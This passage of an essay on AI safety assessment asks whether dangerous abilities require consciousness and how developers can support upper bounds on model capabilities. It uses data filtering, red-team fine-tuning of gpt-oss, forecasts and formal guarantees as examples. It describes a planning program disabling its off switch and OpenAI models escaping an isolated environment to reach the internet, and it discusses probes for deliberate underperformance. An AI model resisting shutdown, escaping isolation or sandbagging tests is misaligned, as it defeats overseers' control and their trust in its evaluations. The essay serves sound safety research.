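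Even self-preservation does not require a wish to live. Suppose a planning program scores each plan by how many parcels its robots will deliver today. The robots will deliver 400 if staff switch the program off at noon, and 800 if the program disables the switch first. A program that always chooses the highest-scoring plan will disable the switch, unless its designers have excluded such plans or made them score badly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea, known as instrumental convergence, that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any final goal. A model that feels no fear may therefore still resist being switched off, though this argument does not show that any particular model will.

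Searle could reply that the parcel program has no *real* goal. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) leaves open whether each kind of agency requires consciousness, including the kind that involves examining and endorsing one's own desires. But if philosophers reserve "desire" for conscious beings, assessors will need another word for whatever makes the program choose the second plan. On Oxford University Press's blog, Olle Häggström argues that superintelligence would still be dangerous even if the Chinese Room argument were correct. *Searle vs Bostrom* also finds Searle's reasoning unconvincing, because Searle compares human thought with a spell-checker, and the difference between them does not rule out a computer that pursues harmful goals.

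Part of the disagreement may come from what people imagine when they hear about dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complains that such debates end up being about people's associations with the word "AI", which for some include an army of evil robots. We can establish that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face did harm without showing that they felt malice.

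### Building AI that is not conscious

Hoel gives a better reason to think that consciousness matters for safety. He proposes "qualiaphobic" AI, neural networks designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them. One approach is to make a network more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and has almost no internal activity that could count as conscious under any theory.

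Hoel argues that an AI system with good reason to believe it was not conscious could not object to being shut down on the ground that its life mattered. It also could not cite mistreatment as a reason to seek power, or decide that its own welfare outweighed humanity's. Developers could reset its memory or put it through unpleasant tests without worrying that it might suffer.

These benefits concern a system's choices rather than its abilities. Hoel wants methods that preserve or closely approximate the original network's outputs. If a network can write exploits, a lookup table that perfectly copied it could write the same ones, although the table would be far too large to build. Some of his methods might reduce ability as a side effect, as disabling Claude's workspace did, but he treats such losses as a drawback.

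Preserving the outputs is also a problem for the claim about choices. If the new network gives the same answer as the old one to every prompt, the redesign does not by itself make it more willing to shut down. That change has to come from what the network learns about its own design, through its prompt or further training. Hoel accepts this, and says the system must believe it is not conscious. He thinks training an ordinary model to say it is not conscious might encourage deception, whereas a model with the new design would have good evidence for the belief.

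Believing that it is not conscious might remove some of a system's reasons for resisting people, but not all. The parcel program's plan does not depend on whether its life matters, so this belief would not change the plan. Hoel acknowledges that a non-conscious system might still resist shutdown for some greater good or learn to deceive people undetected, and that people could still use it to do great harm.

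## Could some abilities require consciousness after all?

A pocket calculator does arithmetic without consciousness, but other abilities may require it. People can drive a familiar route with little conscious thought, yet they usually have to think consciously to learn a new skill or deal with an unfamiliar situation. Mogi (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy*, compares language models to the practised side of human thought, because they learn from a huge body of text before anyone uses them. If the comparison is right, the lack of whatever consciousness adds in people might explain why AI agents still struggle to learn on the job.

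An ability can depend on consciousness only if consciousness affects what people do. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but which does not move the train. *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2015) rejects this comparison, based on experiments that changed people's conscious thoughts and then measured their behaviour. For example, people who decide exactly when and where they will do something are considerably more likely to do it than people who merely think it worth doing.

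### What consciousness might be for

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, gives one of the clearest accounts of what consciousness could do. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces, recalling facts and planning movements. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these processes. Someone who smells smoke can then remember where the extinguisher is, plan a route to it and shout a warning. A system without a workspace might have all these skills but be unable to apply them in turn to the same problem.

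Other theorists link consciousness to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Metacognition lets a doctor notice that a diagnosis is only a guess and order another test, instead of treating the guess as knowledge. VanRullen adds general reasoning and the grounding of concepts in perception and action to the functions that researchers have tied to consciousness.

A system that lacked all these functions would probably have real limits, but engineers can try to build the functions directly. VanRullen notes that several groups have added versions of a global workspace to neural networks to improve performance, without intending to make the networks conscious. If such a network gains a new ability, either the workspace has made it conscious or the ability requires only the workspace, not consciousness.

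### Conscious supremacy

Mogi uses this idea to propose a limit he calls conscious supremacy, by analogy with quantum supremacy. A quantum computer has quantum supremacy at a task if it can finish in a practical time and no ordinary computer can, even though an ordinary computer would finish eventually. Conscious supremacy covers tasks that conscious processes can do but systems without consciousness cannot do in any practical time. Mogi's candidates include shifting attention flexibly, coping with new contexts, making choices and combining many kinds of sensory information.

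Computer scientists can calculate how the work of factoring a large number grows for a quantum computer and for the best known ordinary method. Mogi has no such calculation for consciousness, and admits that he has not yet identified any computation unique to it. His closest parallel is the problem of combining visual features, as when someone picks out a yellow Volkswagen Beetle among other cars. Checking every combination of colour and shape would soon become impossible as the number of features grew. But Mogi illustrates the problem with a picture of a yellow Beetle made by DALL-E, an AI image generator that had to combine the same features.

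Mogi also suggests finding the tasks unique to human minds by subtracting everything AI systems can do from everything people can do. What remains is a list of things machines have not done yet, and it shrinks with each new AI ability. In 2024, for example, he suggested that fully self-driving cars might be impossible without conscious human intervention. That already looks doubtful, because driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, although companies still employ people who can advise a car remotely when it has trouble.

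Mogi (2026), in *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy*, suggests that consciousness evolved to keep the brain's computations reliable even though brain cells fire erratically. Digital memory is far more stable, so digital machines may not need consciousness for this purpose. He also sees no clear reason why unconscious AI systems could not outperform people at tasks traditionally associated with high IQ. Those tasks presumably draw on some of the abilities that most worry safety assessors, such as finding flaws in software.

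VanRullen uses the same term for a broader possibility. If advanced abilities require the algorithms that produce consciousness, scaling up today's designs will eventually "hit a wall", and training models on the missing abilities will not be enough. He presents this as one scenario, not his main view. Even then, he expects the limit to be temporary, because companies would build the missing algorithms into their models, deliberately or by accident.

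### Seeing without awareness

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but respond correctly to objects there. Researchers call this blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues with a patient called DB. When they flashed a light in his blind area and asked him to guess where it was, his eye movements matched its position only weakly, but he could point to it quite accurately. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

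If DB had no visual experience of these things, pointing and telling simple shapes apart do not require such experience. But blindsight provides some evidence that other abilities do. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a patient, GY, had to answer with the opposite of what appeared in his blind area, for instance "right" for an arrow pointing left. He did no better than chance, although he succeeded when he could answer directly, so he apparently could not use the information flexibly.

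Phillips (2021) argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients do have visual experience, but it is so faint that they hesitate to report it. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the signal in a patient's brain varies randomly, and a light raises it by one standard deviation on average. A very cautious patient says "I saw something" only when the signal is at least 2.5 standard deviations above its average without a light, so she will report fewer than 7% of the lights. If she instead has to choose which of two moments contained the light, she can, with the same vision, be right 76% of the time by picking the one with the stronger signal.

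Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found support for this view in a patient called GR, who was accurate only when she reported at least some awareness on a graded scale. Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is blindsight possible under signal detection theory?*, reply that in other cases patients are clearly less aware than their visual sensitivity would suggest. Derrien and colleagues also think caution may not fully explain the difference between the two kinds of test, at least for stationary objects.

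Even if blindsight is unconscious vision, GY's failure does not show that flexible responses require experience. Brain damage weakens the visual signal as well as awareness of it, so the signal may have been too poor for the harder task. Schwitzgebel's *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* discusses the worry that researchers cannot separate signal strength from awareness at all. Trying to might be like studying the effects of height among people whose bones are all the same length.

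### Reasoning under load

In *Evidence that logical reasoning depends on conscious processing*, DeWall, Baumeister and Masicampo (2008) studied logical reasoning, an ability that matters more for AI. They interfered with participants' conscious or unconscious processes and measured how well the participants reasoned.

| What the researchers did | Effect on logical reasoning |
|---|---|
| Kept conscious thought busy with a mental load | Much worse |
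| Hampered unconscious processes by having people suppress certain thoughts | No harm |
| Activated the idea of logic without people's awareness | No improvement, except when the logical conclusions were largely intuitive |
| Encouraged a conscious goal of reasoning well | Better |

Baumeister and colleagues reported that scores under load fell to the level of guessing. VanRullen cites these experiments as a reason to think that general reasoning might depend on consciousness.

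Other researchers dispute how much the unconscious mind can do. *Not Merely Experiential* reports an experiment in which unconscious thought followed the rules of an analytic problem, though it accepts that conscious thought does better at bets that require working out probabilities. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reviews findings that people can combine the meanings of two numbers they did not consciously see. But Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns that some of this evidence is a statistical artefact. Researchers often keep only the participants who scored at chance on a test of awareness, and some of them were aware of the stimulus but had an unlucky score.

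A more basic problem with using the load experiments as evidence about experience is that people who are busy with a second task are still awake and having experiences. They have lost the use of a limited mental resource, which is closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. Baumeister and colleagues similarly distinguish phenomenal awareness, which people share with many animals, from conscious thought, which involves symbols, a sense of self and deliberation. Their conclusions mainly concern conscious thought.

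### Would a machine need what a brain needs?

Even if people cannot reason logically without consciousness, machines might not need it. Newell and Simon's program proved theorems in logic in the 1950s, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. People may need conscious thought for logic because they can keep only a few items in mind at once and have to work through them in order. A program that stores every line of a proof does not have that limit.

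Kim and Chong (2026) point out in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* that consciousness and certain functions may go together because consciousness requires the functions. In that case, an unconscious machine could still have the functions, just as a building can have walls without a roof.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose makes a bolder claim than Mogi. He thinks conscious understanding can do something no computer could do, even with unlimited time. He argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

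It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. For any such system *F* that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

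Penrose's argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reliable ways of establishing truths amount to a program. They then correspond to some formal system *F*.
2. The mathematician trusts her own methods, so she can see that *F* proves only truths and is therefore consistent.
3. By Gödel's reasoning, she can see that *G* is true.
4. *F* cannot prove *G*, so she has established something that her methods could not establish. This contradicts the first step.
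5. So no program that she could recognise as sound captures her methods.
6. Mathematical understanding must therefore involve something that no computer can carry out. Penrose connects it with consciousness and looks for its source in quantum gravity.

Mogi mentions a difficulty with the physics, which is that the quantum effects Penrose needs do not seem to survive at the brain's temperature.

The standard logical objection concerns the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* itself can prove that conditional statement. To go further than *F*, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody knows this about all the methods mathematicians use, and excellent logicians have been wrong about simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege pointing out a contradiction in the system on which Frege had tried to base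 arithmetic.

The program behind a mathematician's thinking might also be too complicated for her to recognise as her own, and then she could not work out which *G* to believe. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced such a program. These replies may be reasonable, but they are not proofs, so his conclusion no longer has the certainty of Gödel's theorem.

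A machine does not have to be infallible. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Penrose's argument compares people with programs they know to be sound, so it is no reason to think that a program that sometimes makes mistakes, as language models do, must fall short of a mathematician who also makes them.

### What AI-written proofs show

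The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the view that research mathematics needs an insight no computer can have, but they do not refute the Gödel argument. Lean's rules are a formal system, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows them. A program could in principle have found that proof by checking every possible string of symbols, so Gödel's theorem never ruled out a computer finding it.

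The hard part was finding the proof in a practical amount of time, and many people would have expected that to require understanding. Someone who shares Penrose's view could credit the insight to Claude's human partner, Levent Alpöge, but most of OpenAI's October proofs involved much less human help.

To test the Gödel argument directly, someone would have to write down the formal system that matches a human mathematician and see whether she could recognise its *G* as true. Nobody has done this. So Penrose may still be right about the mind, but his argument does not identify any formally provable theorem that a machine could not prove.

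### Theories that deny consciousness to computers

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a single whole, so it depends on the system's wiring rather than its program. A conventional computer that simulates a brain is still wired like a computer, so supporters conclude that it is not conscious in the way the brain is. A machine whose physical connections copied the brain's might be conscious and yet give the same answers as the simulation.

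Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on features of living things that computers do not reproduce. On their view, a simulation of a conscious brain only models consciousness, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and a simulated storm can help forecast the weather. To show that computers cannot do something, a biological naturalist would also have to argue that the ability itself depends on living processes.

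These two theories most strongly support the premise that an AI system is not conscious, but they do not settle what it can do. Functional theories, such as global workspace theory, give a reason to link consciousness with ability, but they also allow that a computer could be conscious. An assessor cannot simply combine a premise from each kind of theory, because the theories disagree about what consciousness is.

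### Can anyone establish that a system is not conscious?

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that the evidence cannot settle whether the AI systems that are the strongest candidates for consciousness are in fact conscious. He imagines a future AI that works on the same principles as today's but has every proposed marker of consciousness, including a global workspace. Studies of people might show that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it. But the broadcast might be enough by itself, or it might produce consciousness only in a living organism. Studies of organisms cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every organism is alive.

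McClelland thinks we could tell the difference only with a deep explanation of why any physical process comes with experience, and no theory offers one. Researchers can cautiously extend their findings from people to chimpanzees, whose brains are similar, but with AI they reach what he calls an "epistemic wall". He therefore recommends taking no position on whether such a system would be conscious. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, agrees, and argues that asking the system would not help, because language models learn to imitate people's descriptions of experience and developers usually then train them in how to answer questions about their own consciousness.

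McClelland does not extend this agnosticism to current systems, and thinks doubts about their consciousness are well founded. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to measure the strength of such doubts. They combine 13 views of consciousness with expert judgements on 206 indicators. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it counted against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

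One of the 206 indicators is how well a system solves unfamiliar visual puzzles, because some of the 13 views treat intelligence as relevant to consciousness. On those views, each gain in ability weakens the case that a model is not conscious. The first premise would then be weakest for the most capable systems, whose abilities an assessor most needs to bound.

### What happens when the system succeeds

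Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system is not conscious, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular dangerous ability requires consciousness. If the two questions are independent, the argument supports only 45% confidence that the system lacks the ability. The table shows how these beliefs should change if the system demonstrates the ability, assuming that success was equally likely in each of the cases that allow it.

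| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not conscious, and the ability requires consciousness | 45% | 0% |
| Not conscious, and the ability does not require it | 45% | 82% |
| Conscious, and the ability requires consciousness | 5% | 9% |
| Conscious, and the ability does not require it | 5% | 9% |

After the system succeeds, an assessor who was 50% sure that the ability requires consciousness becomes only 9% sure. An assessor who was 99% sure would instead become about 92% sure that the system is conscious. Both can explain the success afterwards, but neither could have reliably predicted it.

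To use the argument in advance, an assessor needs evidence for each premise from somewhere other than tests of the ability itself. McClelland's wall is an obstacle here too, because evidence that people need consciousness for a task comes from living brains. If the assessor thinks the system is not conscious mainly because it fails at things conscious people can do, the reasoning is circular, and the conclusion rests entirely on the failed tests. If a developer added the missing function by accident, as VanRullen thinks possible, the assessor might keep relying on a limit that no longer existed.

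## What kinds of upper bound can still be supported?

An assessor who cannot show that a system is incapable of something can often defend a narrower claim, such as one that holds only for certain attackers, until a certain date, or while the system lacks some tool or piece of knowledge. A developer can still base decisions on such a claim if it knows what would make the claim false.

### Bounds for a stated attacker

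A relative bound is a claim that no attacker with a stated budget, skill, access and time can get a particular result from a model. In the earlier notation, the claim is that *C*(*B*) is below the threshold *T* for one budget *B*, and it doesn't cover larger budgets. The evidence comes from testers who try to do what the attacker would do and fail.

If testers are only as good as each attacker, their failure to misuse a model is weak evidence that every attacker will fail, because there may be many attackers. Suppose 1,000 groups independently try to misuse a model, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a method that works. A test team no better than one of these groups would almost certainly find nothing, yet the chance that at least one group succeeds is over 99%. Testers therefore need a large advantage over each attacker to make up for being outnumbered.

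Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but could not train a model of this level from scratch. They then took that role themselves, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and trained it further on biology problems, giving it access to a web browser.

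On one test with long written answers, the released version scored zero because it refused to reply, while the version retrained not to refuse beat the human experts. A tester who used only the released version would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get by retraining it.

Even after this training, the model fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, another OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and was only a point ahead on that one. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its High threshold, and in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) it concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either. Comparisons with an older model take little work and are often sensible, but any mistake about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss.

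A relative bound also fails if attackers do something the testers did not try. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an attacker who combines two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, when testers have examined each only separately. Clymer and colleagues say a red team has some lasting advantages when it tests safeguards, such as private knowledge of how they work, but they doubt these would be enough against a system that plans better than people do.

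*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, leaves open how much effort testers should put into raising a model's score, because there is always some way to raise it further. It suggests that it is probably too conservative to put in more effort than a likely attacker would. That may be reasonable for a model the company can withdraw, but it is harder to accept for one whose weights anyone can download.

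### How long the claim has to last

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can claim an upper bound on what the model can do over the next few months, because it can retest the model if someone publishes a better scaffold and withdraw the model if necessary. One developer, in a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess as techniques improve.

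Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. People can copy, modify and share the model where the developer cannot see them, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. An upper bound on what they can do with it must therefore cover every method anyone invents while copies exist.

The claim that a bound will hold for ten years is far stronger than the claim that it will hold for six months. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any six months that someone finds a technique that breaks the bound. It then has a 95% chance of lasting six months but only a 36% chance of lasting ten years. Attacks also get cheaper. If an attack needs $10 million of computing today and the price halves every year, an attacker with $1 million can afford it in less than three and a half years.

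Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer should release weights in full only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions modified by others, including people with malicious aims. The framework also notes that small increases in risk accumulate over many releases. This matters for another of OpenAI's arguments about gpt-oss, that another open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5%, the total risk would rise by 63%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

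### Systems that lack a necessary part

Some bounds come from how a system is built. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give the example of GPT-2, which cannot process audio. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can work this out without testing it. To support such a bound, an assessor needs to know the design and have a reason to think that nobody will add the missing part while the claim is in force.

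A narrow output can give a firm bound. If a chess program can reply only with a legal move, and there are 30 to choose from, each reply carries less than five bits of information. A game of 40 moves then carries less than 200 bits, or about 25 letters of text. The program cannot pass on a laboratory protocol in one game, whatever its network has learned. The bound no longer applies if someone connects the network's weights to a different output.

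A model's narrow subject matter is weaker evidence that it is harmless. Protein language models work on amino acid sequences and cannot hold a conversation, but someone might misuse one to help design a dangerous pathogen.

Bounds that rely on missing tools or access get weaker as systems become more autonomous. Balesni and colleagues note that a highly autonomous system could acquire the tools it lacks without anyone intending it to. The OpenAI models that reached the internet from an isolated environment in July 2026 gained access this way. A bound that assumes a system has no network connection therefore depends on how well the system is isolated.

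### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from ever learning something dangerous. In the best-known experiment, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Before training, their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

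The researchers used harmless questions as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers, the filtered models substantially resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. A likely reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, is that safety fine-tuning often suppresses an ability without removing it.

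When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. So the bound covers only what a model remembers, and someone could get around it by giving the model a search tool. The researchers reply that a person who can find the right document may not need the model. This is fair for a single fact, but a model could still help someone understand and combine a hundred papers. An extra safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of biological text reduced the problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

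O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much retraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing. Getting the data may be the real obstacle. The biology papers came from a larger project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. A bound based on filtering therefore depends mainly on how hard the missing knowledge is to find elsewhere.

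Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models by removing viral proteins from the training data. This made larger models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more thorough by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model on medical text does not have to make up the whole 7,000-fold difference.

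Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by adjusting the model's weights at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about a billion weights, their model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Study | Largest model | Material removed | Retraining to undo it |
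|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Dangerous biology | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion weights | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion weights | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens |

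Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text that Glarou and Jaggi's model had trained on, so their improvement is small in absolute terms, though relatively large. The token counts in the table aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. Anyone who claims that a model resists retraining has to say which ability the retraining failed to restore.

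Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability. Filtering also suits some harms much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It would be hard to remove everything useful for hacking from a model that people buy to write software.

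### Looking inside the model

Balesni and colleagues mention that people could in principle use an understanding of the system itself to argue that it lacks a capability. To argue that a model cannot plan an attack, for example, an assessor would have to show that nothing in its network can do so. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, are far from being able to show this. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one Claude model arrived at its answers and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

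Partial explanations support lower bounds much better than upper bounds. If researchers find the mechanism a model uses to add numbers, they have shown that it can add. If they search for a mechanism and find none, they may have looked in the wrong place, or the model may perform the task in several places at once.

Interpretability can help in a more modest way, by ruling out the possibility that a model failed a test on purpose. Balesni and colleagues suggest training probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to pick up reasoning about deliberate underperformance, but they call the proposal speculative. Researchers would have to show that such a probe works on models that do hold back, and that a model could not learn to evade it.

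Developers can also decide in advance where a model will store unwanted knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates this knowledge in a known set of weights, which the developer then deletes. The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because those weights also tend to absorb knowledge from harmful text that nobody labelled. The developer can keep the complete version for trusted users, but still has to test whether some of the unwanted knowledge ended up in other weights, so the bound depends partly on testing.

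### Forecasts with a safety margin

A forecast can support the claim that a model, or its successor, will stay below a dangerous level until a certain date. The developer extends a trend in test scores and adds a margin for error. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, companies can't run every test all the time, so they set a warning level below the dangerous one. They measure the gap between the two in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods.

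AISI's revision of its doubling time for hacking tasks, from eight months to 4.7, shows how an error in the trend shrinks the margin. A company that trusted the original figure and wanted six months' warning would set its warning level at about 59% of the dangerous task length. At the revised rate, it would get only three and a half months' warning.

Balesni and colleagues write that such an extrapolation assumes that the ability grows predictably, that the fitted trend is accurate, and that the models differ only in their size and in how much computation they use. Developers often introduce new training methods, which break the last assumption. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of predicting capabilities "nascent".

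The margin also has to cover later improvements to an existing model. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review would each use up a fourfold margin in effective compute on their own. A developer could base its margin on its past errors, for example by making it wide enough to have covered 19 of its last 20 forecasts. Few developers have published enough forecasts for anyone to do this properly.

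### Formal guarantees

Some researchers want to replace this kind of judgement with proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system's actions will meet the specification, or will do so with high enough probability.

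Engineers already use something similar in closed settings. In an example from Google DeepMind's paper, an AI system controls cooling in data centres, and a separate check keeps every action within safe operating limits. The limits are few, and engineers know how to measure them. Recent progress in mathematics should make the verifier easier to build, since AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer checks. This progress helps much less with writing an accurate model of a city or a precise definition of harm.

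Bengio and other colleagues derived a bound for cases where nobody knows which theory of the world is right. Their system keeps a list of theories and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. Let *w* be the probability it initially gave the true theory. For any small number *δ*, there is at least a 1 − *δ* chance that the true theory's probability never falls below *δw*. The system can therefore take every theory at or above that level, find the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts for a proposed action, and use it as an upper bound.

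For example, let *w* be 1% and *δ* be 5%, so the cut-off is 0.05%. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.1% predicts a 20% chance of harm, while all the others predict none. The average prediction is a 0.02% chance of harm, which might seem acceptable. The guardrail uses the 20% figure and blocks the action.

The proof requires the true theory to be on the list. The forum LessWrong rejected the post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* under its rule against AI-written text, but the post correctly explains the resulting problem. If the true theory is missing, the theorem gives no bound, not even an approximate one. Checking that it is present would require knowing that the system can represent everything in the world that matters for harm, which is much of the original safety problem. Someone also has to choose a value for *w*, and if it is too high, the guardrail ignores theories it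 should have considered.

The theorem can still be useful despite this objection. Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly, and engineers may have good reason to believe it holds in a closed setting such as a cooling system, though nobody yet has good reason to believe it holds for a model that talks to millions of people.

### A bounded claim written out

Here is how a company might state a relative bound for an invented model that it offers only through its own service.

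| Part of the claim | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Task | Taking full control of a fully updated copy of a named hospital records system |
| Actor | A group of up to five programmers with no experience of attacking software |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, without the model's weights |
| Method | Any prompts, scaffolds and tools, any other public model, and fine-tuning through the company's service |
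| Budget | $50,000 and 30 days |
| Bound | Each group has less than a 1% chance of success |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |

To support the claim, the company hires three teams of professional attackers. Each team gets $500,000, 60 days, the model's weights, permission to train the model further and a version that does not refuse requests. No team gains control of the system, and the best one completes two of the five necessary steps. The same teams succeed on an older copy of the system with known flaws, which shows that they can find a weakness with these methods when there is one.

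Three failures alone cannot establish the 1% figure, since that would take about 300 independent attempts. The figure depends on a judgement that beginners with a tenth of the money will do much worse than professionals. An outside reviewer can test that judgement, for instance by giving the model to a few groups of beginners and measuring how far they get.

The company also lists events that would end the claim before 30 June. It would have to test again if it updated the model, the hospital system changed, or a new scaffold let the model complete a third step. If someone stole the weights, the claim would lapse immediately because it does not cover the kind of access a thief would have.
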